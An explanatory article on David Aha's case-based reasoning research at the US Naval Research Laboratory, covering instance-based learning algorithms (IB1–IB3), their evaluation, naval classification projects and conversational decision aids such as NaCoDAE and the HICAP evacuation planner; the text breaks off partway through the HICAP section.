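# David Aha and Case-Based Reasoning at the US Naval Research Laboratory

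## The Adaptive Systems Section, David Aha and the case-based reasoning community

David W. Aha is a machine learning researcher who joined the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, D.C., in 1992. Much of his work there concerns case-based reasoning (CBR), a method of solving new problems by retrieving similar past ones and reusing or adapting their solutions. A case is a stored record of a past problem, its solution and often the outcome, and a case library is the set of cases a system can retrieve. Lawyers reason this way when they argue from precedent, as do doctors when a patient reminds them of an earlier one. Aha's group used the idea to build software for the Navy, at first mainly decision aids for finding faults and planning operations, and later agents that can change their own goals.

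Aha noted in *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application* (1998) that cognitive scientists use the term "case-based reasoning" for a model of how people think, AI researchers for a computational method, and builders of expert systems (programs that give specialist advice) for a way of designing software. The Navy work fits the last two senses.

### The Navy's AI centre

The Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI) dates from 1981 and is part of the Naval Research Laboratory's Information Technology Division. The laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists four research sections. Intelligent Systems studies human cognition and human-robot interaction, including how to predict and prevent procedural errors. Interactive Systems builds interfaces that link language to gesture and touch. Perceptual Systems works on cameras and other sensors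 for autonomous machines.

The Adaptive Systems Section, which Aha led for twelve years, does basic and applied research in machine learning, autonomous systems and mobile robotics. Its applications include autonomous underwater, surface, ground and air vehicles, command and control, intelligent decision aids, and lessons learned systems, which store what people learned in earlier operations so that others can find it. Scientists often work across the centre's sections. According to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI)* page, the centre's mission is to link theory and application through demonstration projects and "deployable prototypes".

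### From Irvine to Washington

Aha took his PhD at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) in 1990 and held three postdoctoral positions before he came to the laboratory, according to a Lehigh University biography. In 1987, while still a student, he started what may be his most widely used contribution, an archive of test datasets that anyone could copy over the internet. It is now the UCI Machine Learning Repository. He wanted a shared store for people studying supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict answers from examples that include the correct answer. He told UCI (2019) that he began with a few datasets that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and waited until he had at least 25 before publicising the archive. UCI's (1990) index of 3 March listed 48 databases and named Aha as site librarian. By October 2019 the collection held 469 datasets and had drawn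 more than 38,000 citations since 1998.

UMBC ebiquity's *David Aha*, an undated profile from a research group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, lists Aha as head of the Intelligent Decision Aids Group at the Navy laboratory. The profile probably dates from 2006 or shortly before, because it describes a journal issue with a 2006 copyright as "upcoming". According to the account that Lehigh University published, he led the Adaptive Systems Section from 2007 to 2019 and then became director of NCARAI. It is unclear how far the section continued the older group, though decision aids remain part of its remit.

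Other sources fit those dates. A biographical note in a report on a 2017 conference lists Aha as the section's leader, and UCI called him director of the centre in October 2019. *Data at the Edge*, an undated article from the military communications association AFCEA, also quotes him as director. There seems to be no public statement of his position from 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain whether he still holds the post.

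Besides building his own systems, Aha has put considerable effort into evaluating other people's. According to a biography from Lehigh University, he led or co-led the evaluation teams for four programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programs covered transfer learning (using what a system learned in one task to help with another), deep learning, explainable AI, and, in SAIL-ON, coping with unfamiliar situations. He did the same for a transfer learning program at the Office of Naval Research.

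### The cycle

The 1998 survey, which grew out of an invited conference talk, describes CBR as a five-step loop. For example, a technician might use this loop to repair a washing machine that stops with water in the drum.

1. Retrieve: the technician looks through records of past jobs for similar problems and finds a machine of the same make that would not drain. The cause was a blocked filter, and cleaning it worked.
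2. Reuse: cleaning the filter becomes the candidate solution, perhaps combined with advice from other records or from the manual.
3. Revise: this model has its filter behind a rear panel, so the technician changes the procedure to suit.
4. Review: the technician tries the repair. If water still stands in the drum, the solution needs further revision, and the next thing to check might be a kinked hose.
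5. Retain: the technician considers adding the new problem, the revised solution and the outcome to the library as a new case.

Many introductions to the field instead give four steps, following a 1994 model by Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that may adapt an old solution as it reuses it, then evaluates the result and revises it if necessary. Aha makes evaluation a separate step, with a path back to revision. The work is much the same in both versions, but his drawing makes it easier to see that a system can fail several times before it has anything worth storing.

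Everything in the loop depends on what counts as similar. A common scheme describes each case by a list of attributes, scores the match on each attribute, and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i(q_i,c_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $q$ is the new problem, $c$ is a stored case, $s_i$ is their similarity (between 0 and 1) on attribute $i$, and $w_i$ is the importance of that attribute. For the washing machine, the symptom should weigh far more than the colour of the door. An expert can set the weights, or the system can learn them. Even with good weights, the most similar case may not be the easiest to adapt. As Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues point out, CBR researchers commonly assumed that it was, and several authors have since questioned the assumption.

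### Lazy and eager

Aha saw on-demand computation as the link between CBR and other fields. He called this approach lazy problem solving. By his definition, a purely lazy system leaves its data unprocessed until someone asks a question, answers by combining information from the stored data (which makes it data-driven), and then discards any intermediate results. An eager system instead compiles its data into a general model before any questions arrive, discards the data, and answers every question from the model.

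His two examples are the k-nearest neighbour classifier and the decision tree. A nearest-neighbour program given a thousand repair records only stores them. When a new fault comes in, the program finds the $k$ most similar records, often three or five, predicts the kind of fault from them, and discards the comparison. A decision tree program builds a tree of tests before any new fault comes in. It finds the attribute that best separates one kind of fault from another, splits the records on it, and repeats the process in each branch. It then classifies a new fault by following a single path from the root to a leaf.

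Aha lists many advantages of lazy learning. Experts find it easier to supply cases than to state rules, and they often describe their own thinking in terms of past cases. Adding a case takes little effort. Because the cases stay in raw form, one library can serve several purposes, whereas a set of rules usually serves only the purpose it was made for. The system can justify an answer by showing the precedent. It can also work when the user knows only some of the values, and a stored history of earlier states can help it distinguish two situations that look alike. He argues that lazy learning is most useful where one answer covers many unconnected groups of cases. Pronunciation and grammar are full of such exceptions, and a learner that summarises early tends to miss them.

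CBR can be slow to answer queries. The simplest exact search compares the query with every case in the library, so search time grows in proportion to the library's size. CBR also needs more storage, and someone has to define similarity and adaptation carefully. Aha also warned that CBR does not eliminate the work of building an expert system. Writing good cases takes skill, and some companies that bought commercial CBR tools gave up when they found they had to hire consultants or train their own case authors.

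Corporate politics caused one of his failures. Marc Goodman built a system for Nestlé UK's coffee roasting machines that compared a machine's current state with recorded ones and used a simulator to predict trouble. Its users liked it and it greatly reduced costs, but it was left without backing, which ended the near-term prospects for CBR at the company.

Aha did not recommend purely lazy algorithms. He wrote that few machine learning researchers used them, because they waste memory and processing time. Most cached something, such as a reduced set of cases or a set of attribute weights. Other researchers made eager methods lazier. A lazy decision tree, for instance, grows only the path needed for the current question, so it never tests an attribute whose value is missing. Lazy and eager are better seen as two ends of a scale, with most useful systems in between. Aha still preferred the term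 "lazy learning" to "instance-based" or "memory-based" learning, because those terms describe only what a system stores and not when it does its work.

### Neighbours the field had overlooked

Aha's main complaint in the survey is that few CBR publications used what researchers in other disciplines already knew about reasoning from stored cases. He did not argue that those researchers often studied the whole CBR cycle, and he granted that adapting symbolic solutions in particular was uncommon outside CBR. The overlap is in storing, comparing and retrieving cases.

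Aha's best evidence comes from pattern recognition. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the k-nearest neighbour classifier in 1951, long before anyone spoke of CBR. Later researchers in that field studied at length which cases a system could safely delete. Some followed a 1972 paper by Dennis Wilson and removed the cases that a classifier got wrong, on the theory that these were atypical. Peter Hart had earlier popularised the opposite approach of deleting the cases the classifier gets right, because the atypical ones show where the boundary between classes runs. Yet AI researchers were still working on case deletion, and a paper on it won the best paper award at IJCAI, a leading international conference. Aha wrote that pattern recognition results "continue to be re-invented in other communities". He included his own work in this criticism, describing an algorithm he had published with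 Dennis Kibler as a simplification of Hart's.

He took locally weighted regression from statistics. This method fits a new curve around each query and gives nearby data more weight. Statisticians had explored many more adjustable parameters for such methods than AI researchers usually considered.

Aha's argument is bibliographic. He did not count how many CBR papers ignored the older work, and the closest he came to a test was his own cloud classification project, where a feature selection method from machine learning raised accuracy. But the duplicated algorithms are evidence that is hard to dismiss.

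Some CBR researchers had claimed that psychology experiments supported nearest-neighbour retrieval. Aha called the claim misleading. A book by Edward Smith and Douglas Medin had inspired several of these researchers. It argued that there was support for exemplar models, in which people classify a thing by comparing it with remembered examples. But in those models every remembered example contributes according to its similarity, whereas a nearest-neighbour program uses only the closest few.

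The exemplar models that Aha describes also rely on a law that Roger Shepard proposed: the chance that a person confuses two stimuli falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. In simplified form, the probability that someone puts item $x$ in category $A$ is

$$P(A\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}e^{-d(x,a)}}{\sum_{j}e^{-d(x,j)}}$$

where $d$ is distance and the lower sum runs over all remembered examples. Suppose a person remembers one example of $A$ at distance 1 from the new item and three examples of $B$ at distance 1.5. A program that consults the single nearest neighbour answers $A$. In the exemplar model $A$ has a weight of about 0.37 and the three $B$s together have 0.67, so the person should answer $B$ about 65% of the time.

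Aha reported "enormous support" for the view that people categorise from stored examples, and objected only to the retrieval rule that CBR researchers had read into it. He also passed on a warning from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that exemplar models and abstraction models can behave almost identically, so a good fit to human data does not show how people store what they know. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues later argued that, because relations between the parts of a situation are central to human judgments of similarity, systems that reduce a case to a flat list of features are unlikely to be good models of human thought, whichever retrieval rule they use.

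### Conferences and collections

Aha also promoted these themes as an editor and organiser. In 1997 he edited a collection of articles on lazy learning, to which the survey refers readers. He and Ian Watson of the University of Auckland were program chairs of the fourth International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning, held in Vancouver in 2001. Its proceedings are Aha and Watson (2001), *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development*. He was program chair again, with Jean Lieber, for the June 2017 conference in Trondheim, Norway. Those proceedings, Aha and Lieber (2017), have the same title and include papers on analogy and deep learning as well as the field's usual subjects. The profile at UMBC ebiquity credits him with organising 15 international conferences and workshops by about 2006, and with serving on the editorial boards of three journals, including *Machine Learning*.

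The broadest of these efforts was a special issue of *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. Aha, Marling and Watson (2006) trace it in their introduction, *Case-based reasoning commentaries*, to a 2003 workshop in New Zealand that Watson chaired with Alec Holt. The delegates listed the main topics of CBR, chose influential publications for each, and invited experts who had not attended to help write them up. The issue contains 19 short commentaries by 41 authors. Aha was lead author of the one on conversational CBR, in which the user answers questions in any order and the ranking of cases changes after each answer. Medicine, law and education each have a commentary, and another covers both cognitive science and the steps of the CBR cycle. No commentary is devoted to statistics or pattern recognition, neighbouring fields whose work Aha had eight years earlier urged CBR researchers to take up.

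## Instance-based learning algorithms and their use on naval data

Aha's own research began with the nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the pattern recognition methods that he later urged CBR researchers to study. In *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991) developed it into three programs, IB1, IB2 and IB3, which learn from examples one at a time. Dennis Kibler was Aha's doctoral adviser at UC Irvine and Marc Albert was a fellow student. In instance-based learning (IBL), a program classifies a new example by its similarity to stored examples, without building general rules. IBL covers only part of the CBR cycle because it does not adapt old solutions. The three researchers chose this narrow problem because they could analyse it mathematically, and they thought larger CBR systems would be hard to understand without that analysis.

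### IB1 and the coverage lemma

Each example is a list of $n$ attribute values and a class. The similarity of two examples $x$ and $y$ is

$$\text{Similarity}(x,y)=-\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i,y_i)}$$

For a numeric attribute, $f$ is the squared difference $(x_i-y_i)^2$. For a yes/no or symbolic attribute, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. Similarity is therefore the negative of the straight-line distance between two examples, so identical examples score 0. The program rescales each numeric attribute by the lowest and highest values it has seen so far, so that cholesterol readings in the hundreds do not outweigh an attribute that runs from 1 to 4. It treats a missing value as maximally different from the value it is compared with.

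IB1 compares each training example with those already stored, predicts the class of the most similar one, records whether the prediction was right, and stores the new example either way. It differs from the plain nearest-neighbour classifier only in that it rescales attribute values, processes examples one at a time, and has a rule for missing values.

How many examples does it need? Suppose there are two attributes, both between 0 and 1, so that every example is a point in the unit square. The coverage lemma gives a sample size at which nearly every future query will have a stored example close by. If

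$$N>\frac{\lceil\sqrt2/\varepsilon\rceil^2}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\lceil\sqrt2/\varepsilon\rceil^2}{\delta}$$

then, with confidence greater than $1-\delta$, all points lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of some stored example, except for a set of points with total probability less than $\gamma$.

The proof cuts the square into $k^2$ equal cells, where $k=\lceil\sqrt2/\varepsilon\rceil$, so any two points in the same cell are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Cells with probability below $\gamma/k^2$ can be ignored, because their total probability is less than $\gamma$. The chance that $N$ random examples all miss a particular remaining cell is at most $(1-\gamma/k^2)^N$, which is less than $e^{-N\gamma/k^2}$. There are at most $k^2$ such cells, so the chance of missing at least one is below $k^2e^{-N\gamma/k^2}$. Setting this expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the bound.

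With $\varepsilon=\gamma=\delta=0.1$, $\sqrt2/0.1$ is 14.14, which rounds up to 15, so there are 225 cells. The bound is $2250\times\ln 2250$, or about 17,400 examples.

With $n$ attributes the number of cells becomes $\lceil\sqrt n/\varepsilon\rceil^n$, so the bound grows at least exponentially with $n$. At the same settings, the bound is about 460 examples for one attribute, 640,000 for three and 23 million for four.

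Two theorems build on the lemma. The first concerns a region of the square that contains all the members of some class. IB1 can make mistakes only within $\varepsilon$ of the region's boundary, apart from a set of probability less than $\gamma$. The second theorem bounds the error rate. If the boundary is no longer than $L$ and the probability density never exceeds $B$, the strip around the boundary has probability of at most $2\varepsilon LB$, and the total error is below $2\varepsilon LB+\gamma$. The number of examples needed is then polynomial in $L$, $B$ and the inverse of the error allowed. The region may have any shape and be in several pieces, as long as its boundary has finite length.

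These worst-case guarantees are very loose. For a square region with sides of one half, evenly scattered data, and an error of at most 10% with 90% confidence, the second theorem's bound is about three million examples. For data with 16 attributes, such as the congressional voting records described below, the lemma's bound at the settings used above has 29 digits, yet IB1 reached about 92% accuracy on those records with 350 examples. The theory is more useful for what it implies about storage. Only examples near a boundary help locate it, so a program could discard most of the others.

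### IB2 and IB3

IB2 follows the same steps as IB1 but stores only the examples it misclassifies. The reasoning is that most misclassified examples lie near a boundary between classes, so they are roughly the ones worth keeping.

IB2's practice of storing the examples it misclassifies fails when the data contain errors. A corrupted example usually has a different class from its neighbours, so IB2 misclassifies and stores it. Because of the stored example, IB2 then misclassifies sound examples nearby and stores those too. In one test, Aha and colleagues gave IB2 250 artificial examples in which each attribute value had a 10% chance of being replaced at random. It kept 76, of which 20 were corrupted.

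IB3 adds a probation period. For each training example it takes these steps:

1. It finds the most similar stored example that has already proved itself, and predicts that example's class. If none has proved itself yet, it picks a stored example at a random rank in the order of similarity.
2. If the prediction is wrong, it stores the new example on probation.
3. It updates the record of every stored example at least as similar to the new one as the example it used in step 1. Each record counts how often the stored example's class matched that of a newcomer.
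4. It deletes any of these whose record is now significantly poor.

When training ends, only proven examples take part in predictions. On the same 250 artificial examples IB3 used 25, none of them corrupted.

An example proves itself by being right significantly more often than its class occurs. A fixed pass mark would be unfair, since examples of a common class are often right by luck. IB3 therefore puts a confidence interval around the example's accuracy and another around the frequency of its class. It accepts the example if the first interval lies wholly above the second, and goes on waiting if they overlap. The 1991 paper cites a statistics textbook for the interval. Aha (1990), in *A Study of Instance-Based Algorithms for Supervised Learning Tasks*, his dissertation, prints it:

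$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ is now the number of trials, and $z$ comes from a table of the normal distribution. IB3 uses 90% confidence for acceptance, so $z$ is about 1.645.

The paper follows one example from a task of recognising digits on a faulty display. It was right in 46% of 53 attempts, and its class made up 12% of the 250 training examples. The formula gives an interval of 35% to 57% for the example's accuracy and 9% to 16% for its class's frequency. IB3 accepts the example because the lower end of the accuracy interval, 35%, is above the upper end of the frequency interval, 16%. The intervals are wide at first, and this example was not accepted until IB3 had processed 120 training examples.

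The test for deletion is reversed and uses 75% confidence, so a moderately bad record is enough to delete an instance. The confidence level for acceptance must be chosen with some care, because performance on the digit data fell off quickly at 95%.

### The comparison with C4

Aha and colleagues compared the three programs with C4, Ross Quinlan's decision tree program, on six datasets. They trained each program on 200 to 350 examples, tested it on others, and averaged the results of 50 random trials. The figures in brackets are the share of training examples used for predictions. For IB3, this excludes stored examples whose reliability was still being tested.

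| Dataset | IB1 | IB2 | IB3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 91.8% | 90.9% (11.1%) | 91.6% (7.4%) | 95.5% |
| Primary tumour | 34.7% | 32.9% (71.3%) | 38.6% (16.4%) | 37.8% |
| Digit display | 70.5% | 62.4% (41.5%) | 71.7% (28.7%) | 68.3% |
| Waveform | 75.2% | 69.6% (32.5%) | 73.8% (14.6%) | 70.7% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 75.7% | 71.4% (30.4%) | 78.0% (7.7%) | 75.5% |
| Hungarian heart disease | 58.7% | 55.9% (36.0%) | 80.5% (7.5%) | 78.2% |

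IB3 scored higher than C4 on five of the six datasets, though the gap on the tumour data is within the margin of error. Its best result was on the Hungarian heart data, where it scored almost 22 points higher than IB1 while using 7.5% of the examples. Its 2.3-point lead over C4 there is less certain than it might seem from 50 trials, because every trial drew on the same few hundred patients.

C4 clearly performed best on the voting data, where the task is to predict a member of Congress's party from 16 votes. A decision tree suits this task because it splits on one attribute at a time. In similar experiments for the dissertation, C4 needed between one and five of the votes, whereas IB3 gives all 16 equal weight.

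That equal weighting is the most serious limit of all three programs. In the dissertation, Aha tested them on the digit display with its 7 attributes and again with 17 irrelevant ones added. IB3's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 46.6%, while C4's fell only from 68.9% to 66.9%. In another experiment, with a single relevant attribute, the number of examples IB3 needed to reach 95% accuracy rose exponentially with the number of irrelevant attributes, as the coverage lemma had predicted. Aha designed a successor, IB4, that learns a weight for each attribute.

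IB3 also cannot distinguish errors from small, genuine subgroups. An example from a rare group has few neighbours of its own class, so it builds up a poor classification record and IB3 deletes it. This filtering makes IB3 less suited to data with many small, unconnected groups, where Aha thought lazy learning was most useful.

### Hart's rule and later tests

Aha and colleagues noted in 1991 that IB2 resembled Peter Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule of 1968, and Aha later called it a simplification of that rule. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of methods for evening out class sizes, explains that Hart's rule starts with one random example, adds each example that the stored ones misclassify, and repeats the pass until it adds nothing more. IB2 makes one pass and rescales the attributes. The single pass is useful because IB2 can take in new examples as they arrive without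 keeping all the old ones.

The resemblance shows up in the results as well. Wilson and Martinez (2000), in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, compared ways of discarding examples on 31 datasets from the UCI repository. They trained on nine tenths of each dataset, tested on the rest, and rotated the parts. Then they repeated the experiment after giving 10% of the training examples a wrong class. These are some of the averages:

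| Method | Accuracy | Examples kept | Accuracy with 10% wrong classes | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all data | 82.1% | 100% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Hart's rule | 76.5% | 26.7% | 68.1% | 38.3% |
| IB2 | 76.6% | 26.6% | 67.8% | 38.3% |
| IB3 | 78.9% | 16.1% | 72.1% | 18.9% |
| DROP3 | 81.1% | 14.3% | 80.0% | 11.5% |

IB2 is practically the same as Hart's rule, and Wilson and Martinez put both among methods "mostly of historical significance". IB3 was more accurate than IB2 and stored fewer examples, but it handled noise poorly for an algorithm designed to tolerate it. Noise lowered its accuracy by almost seven points, compared with about three when every example was kept. On small datasets, IB3 sometimes accepted no examples.

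DROP3, the authors' own method, did better. It first removes examples whose labels don't match their neighbours'. It then works towards the class boundaries, deleting an example whenever the examples that rely on it would be classified at least as well without it. Unlike IB3, it needs the whole training set at the start.

The test may have disadvantaged IB3 somewhat, because Wilson and Martinez ran every method with three neighbours, whereas IB3 uses one. Aha and colleagues had already warned that a three-neighbour version would do poorly on small training sets, because it needs three accepted examples nearby to make a sound prediction. The 2000 paper also describes IB3's confidence level for deletion as 70%, whereas the original has 75%. I doubt either point fully explains the eight-point gap with DROP3 on noisy data.

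In the same experiments, nearest neighbour scored 79.6% on the Hungarian heart data and 95.6% on the voting data when it used all the data, three neighbours and a different distance measure. Beside those figures, two of the 1991 results look much smaller: IB3's largest gain over IB1, on the Hungarian data, and its clear loss to C4, on the voting data. The new measure treats two symbolic values as close if they tend to occur with the same classes, so a vote only weakly related to party has little effect on the distance. IB1's way of measuring similarity and its reliance on one neighbour probably explain a good part of both IB3's gain on the Hungarian data and its shortfall on the voting data.

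Researchers are still working on ways to discard examples. *Meta-Instance Selection. Instance Selection as a Classification Problem with Meta-Features* (2025) names DROP3 and ICF as the most widely used methods. Some current work aims to make the process faster. *Randomized Weighted Distance Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) presents a randomised method that condensed a dataset of 60,000 records almost 500 times faster than the non-random version, but its error rate was 7.2% instead of 4.7%.

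### Submarine sonograms

At the Naval Research Laboratory, Aha soon tried these methods on naval data. Fala and Walker, researchers at the Naval Air Warfare Center, had built a case-based program to identify submarines from sonograms, images of underwater sound in which steady tones appear as lines. They had interviewed three anti-submarine warfare technicians, whose accounts suggested that they compared new images with known ones. The program seemed to do well, but its designers had not compared it with any standard method. In *Case-Based Sonogram Classification* (1994), Aha and Harrison repeated the study and added the comparisons.

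The data set had only 21 sonograms. The researchers excluded one because it was the only example of its class, which left 20 cases in four classes. Each case listed the number of lines in each of 128 frequency bands. They removed one case at a time, classified it using the other 19, and counted how many they classified correctly. Always guessing the most common class would be correct 40% of the time.

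Fala and Walker used three similarity measures. MATCHES counts the bands in which two sonograms agree about whether there are any lines. HITS adds up the lines they share. MISSES adds up the lines in the new sonogram that fall in bands where the stored one has none. These scored 70%, 85% and 30% respectively. Aha and Harrison noticed that MISSES measures difference, so the program had been choosing the least suitable case. With the sign reversed, MISSES scored 75%.

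Of the standard methods, ordinary nearest neighbour scored 70%, or 85% when it added up absolute differences instead of squared ones. A neural network also reached 85%, after the researchers had tried 384 combinations of settings. The decision tree program C4.5 scored 60% and the rule learner CN2 scored 40%. The original HITS measure was therefore as good as any other method on the same data, which is what the researchers had set out to establish.

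They then tried combinations. MATCHES minus MISSES classified all 20 cases correctly using raw line counts. It scored 65% when they divided each count by the sonogram's total number of lines. Division probably made MISSES almost irrelevant, because its total could then never exceed 1, while MATCHES still changed by whole numbers.

The perfect score is weak evidence. It was the best of 24 results from testing four combinations of measures on six versions of the data, and each of the 20 cases is worth five percentage points. The researchers also scored generously. When several stored cases tied as most similar, they counted a success if any of them had the right class. Even without these problems, a method with a true accuracy of 86% would get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty.

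Aha and Harrison wrote that they did not know whether the result would hold on larger datasets. They expected that good accuracy there would require more expert knowledge, such as which parts of a sonogram the technicians look at.

### Clouds

The cloud project had far more data. Richard Bankert, of the laboratory's marine meteorology division in Monterey, California, was working on interpreting satellite images automatically for weather forecasting. In *A Probabilistic Neural Network Approach to Cloud Classification*, Bankert, Rabindra and Sengupta used a neural network to sort image samples into ten classes, including clear sky. Bankert reported an average accuracy of 77.1% over 100 random samplings of the data, and 91.2% with five broader classes.

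The database held only a few thousand image samples, each described by 204 features that measured brightness, texture and physical properties. Many of the features were redundant or irrelevant, which is when nearest-neighbour methods do worst. Aha and Bankert compared ways of choosing a smaller set in *Feature Selection for Case-Based Classification of Cloud Types*.

Bankert had earlier used a clustering program to score sets of features and a neural network to classify. However, features that form neat clusters may not be the ones that make the classifier accurate. Aha and Bankert instead used the same case-based classifier for both jobs, a design known as a wrapper. The program scores each set of features by how accurately the classifier predicts with it.

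Choosing which features to keep takes a lot of testing. One common search starts with every feature, tries leaving out each in turn, drops the one whose removal does the least harm, and repeats. If it started with 204 features and ran to the end, it would score more than 20,000 sets. A neural network would need training for each set, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier needs almost none. In his 1998 survey, Aha gave this as the reason for choosing a case-based method, but he did not quantify the gain in accuracy.

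The chosen features were also useful to other classifiers. Bankert and Aha reported in *Improvement to a Neural-Network Cloud Classifier* (1996) that feature selection had improved the original neural network. One of the algorithms they examined kept 11 of the 204 features.

In *Cloud Classification Using Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Aha and Bankert (1997) tried a different way to improve the classification of 16-by-16-pixel image regions. They gave each cloud type a string of binary digits, had the program predict each digit separately, and chose the type whose string was closest to the result. If the strings differ enough from one another, the program can get a few digits wrong and still choose the right type. For example, ten cloud types can have 15-digit strings that all differ in at least seven places, which allows for any three wrong digits. Accuracy rose again, but the program was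 slower and needed more storage.

A later classifier for images from the GOES weather satellites also used a wrapper to select features. A similar backward search scored each feature set by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier performed with it.

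## Decision aids for troubleshooting and evacuation planning

The sonogram and cloud classifiers start with a full description of each new example. A technician with a broken machine rarely has a full description of the problem, because some tests are slow or expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones matter. Conversational case-based reasoning (CCBR) builds up the description by asking questions, and the user answers whichever ones are easy.

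*Advances in conversational case-based reasoning* (Aha, McSherry and Yang, 2006) credits Inference Corporation with pioneering conversational case-based reasoning (CCBR) in software for customer help desks. Aha's group built its own CCBR program, NaCoDAE (Navy Conversational Decision Aids Environment), mainly to find ways to make case libraries easier to write.

### Ranking cases and questions

A NaCoDAE case holds a solution and a list of questions with the answers that go with it. The lists differ from case to case, since a question about fuses may have no bearing on a worn part. Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues (1999), in *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning*, give the scoring rule for a version of NaCoDAE that they adapted for planning:

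$$\text{score}(q,c)=\frac{\text{matches}(q,c)-\text{mismatches}(q,c)}{\text{size}(c)}$$

Here $q$ is the set of answers so far, $c$ is a stored case, and size is the number of question-answer pairs in that case. Unanswered questions count as neither matches nor mismatches, so every case's score starts at 0 and can end anywhere between −1 and 1. The program ranks the remaining questions by how often they occur among the top-ranked cases.

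Here is an invented library of three cases for a faulty water pump:

| Solution | Power light on? | Weak flow? | Noisy? | Casing hot? | Recent power cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace fuse | No | – | – | – | Yes |
| Clean strainer | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Replace bearing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – |

The question about the power light comes first because all three cases contain it. If the user answers yes, the fuse case's score drops to −1/2, while the strainer case rises to 1/3 and the bearing case to 1/4. If the program now ranks the strainer and bearing cases highest, the questions about flow and noise come next, since both cases include them. The user reports that the flow is normal, which raises the bearing case to 2/4 and returns the strainer case to 0. If the user adds that the pump is noisy, the bearing case rises to 3/4 and the strainer case to 1/3.

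The conversation ends when the user selects a case. Many CCBR programs also stop automatically once a case's score passes a fixed threshold. In their 2006 review, Aha and colleagues criticised such thresholds because continuing the conversation might reveal a better solution. With a threshold of 0.3, the program in the pump example would have stopped after one answer and recommended cleaning the strainer. The review describes a safer rule used in Top Case, David McSherry's product recommendation program, which stops only when no remaining answer could change the outcome.

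### Writing the case library

After that one answer, the strainer case ranked above the bearing case only because its list of questions was shorter. An author who adds a harmless extra question to a case therefore makes it rise more slowly in the ranking. Cases also cause trouble when they describe the same symptom at different levels of detail, or when they duplicate or contradict one another. Vendors issued guidelines for authors, but these guidelines are hard to follow throughout a large library. Aha thought the effort of learning to write cases was perhaps the most serious concern about CCBR.

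CLIRE, a component of NaCoDAE, rewrites a library to fit the guidelines. It converts the cases into a modified decision tree, edits the tree, and then extracts revised cases from it. In an ordinary decision tree for the pump library, the first question would be about the power light and the second, if the light is on, about the flow. Those two questions are enough to separate all three cases, so the nine question-answer pairs shrink to five. The answers "light on" and "normal flow" now give the bearing case a perfect score instead of a half. But with this much pruning, a user who can't judge the flow no longer has the question about the hot casing to fall back on.

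Aha reported significant gains in retrieval precision and efficiency for the rewritten libraries his group tested, but his survey gives no figures. The gains depended on the test conditions. His group was also looking at ways to take question weights from the CLIRE tree so that authors would not have to set them by hand.

Library authors must also account for what users type at the start. If someone writes that the pump is dead, the program should not ask whether the power light is on. Some commercial tools let authors write rules that link phrases to questions and questions to one another, but a library might need a huge number of them. Aha's group instead had the author model the objects in the library and how the questions relate to them, so that the program could work out implied answers. According to the 2006 review, this made conversations significantly more efficient and left authors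 a fairly small model to maintain.

### The troubleshooting service

Some Navy weapons systems come with several volumes of troubleshooting instructions, and sailors on short postings have little time to master them. Aha's 1998 survey describes how these sailors contacted one of four Fleet Technical Service Centers, where staff used a CCBR tool to ask a few questions and guide them to a solution. The tool offered several questions at a time, so a sailor who couldn't answer one could move on to another.

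The centres handled between two and ten calls a week in this way. Aha counted the service as a success but did not report how many faults it solved or how much time it saved. He also did not name the tool, so it is unclear whether the service used NaCoDAE.

In *Conversational Case-Based Planning for Agent Team Coordination*, Giampapa and Sycara (2001) describe a research use of NaCoDAE outside the Navy laboratory. They integrated it into a prototype system of cooperating software agents to determine which agents should take which roles.

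### HICAP

Aha's group and researchers at the University of Maryland next adapted NaCoDAE for planning. *HICAP* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 1999) describes a tool to help military staff plan noncombatant evacuation operations, in which troops take civilians out of a country where their lives are in danger. These operations can involve hundreds of subtasks and thousands of evacuees. Doctrine, the military's official guidance, sets out the general tasks, but commanders have to adapt them to each operation.

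The developers studied unclassified doctrine and reports. They also interviewed evacuation experts at the Center for Naval Analyses, according to *Case-Based Reasoning for Decision Making* (Nau and Munoz-Avila, 1999). They encoded the doctrine as a hierarchical task network (HTN) of more than 200 tasks, which breaks large tasks into ordered subtasks until only concrete actions remain. HICAP displays the tasks beside the task force's chain of command and shows which unit is responsible for each.

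That display alone could prevent some mistakes. In Operation Eastern Exit, the 1991 evacuation from Mogadishu, planners never assigned anyone to inspect the evacuees before they boarded, and one evacuee produced a weapon during a helicopter flight.

For many tasks, doctrine gives a single breakdown into subtasks. When several are possible, HICAP stores each one as a case, which consists of the task, conditions written as questions and answers, and the resulting subtasks. Some cases are standard procedures and others are episodes from past evacuations. The planner can apply a standard procedure only if all its questions have been answered and every answer matches. A past episode needs only a partial match, so the planner may choose it even if some questions are unanswered or some answers differ. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain that standard procedures are typically used rigidly. Past episodes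 would be of little help under the same rule, since no two evacuations are quite alike.

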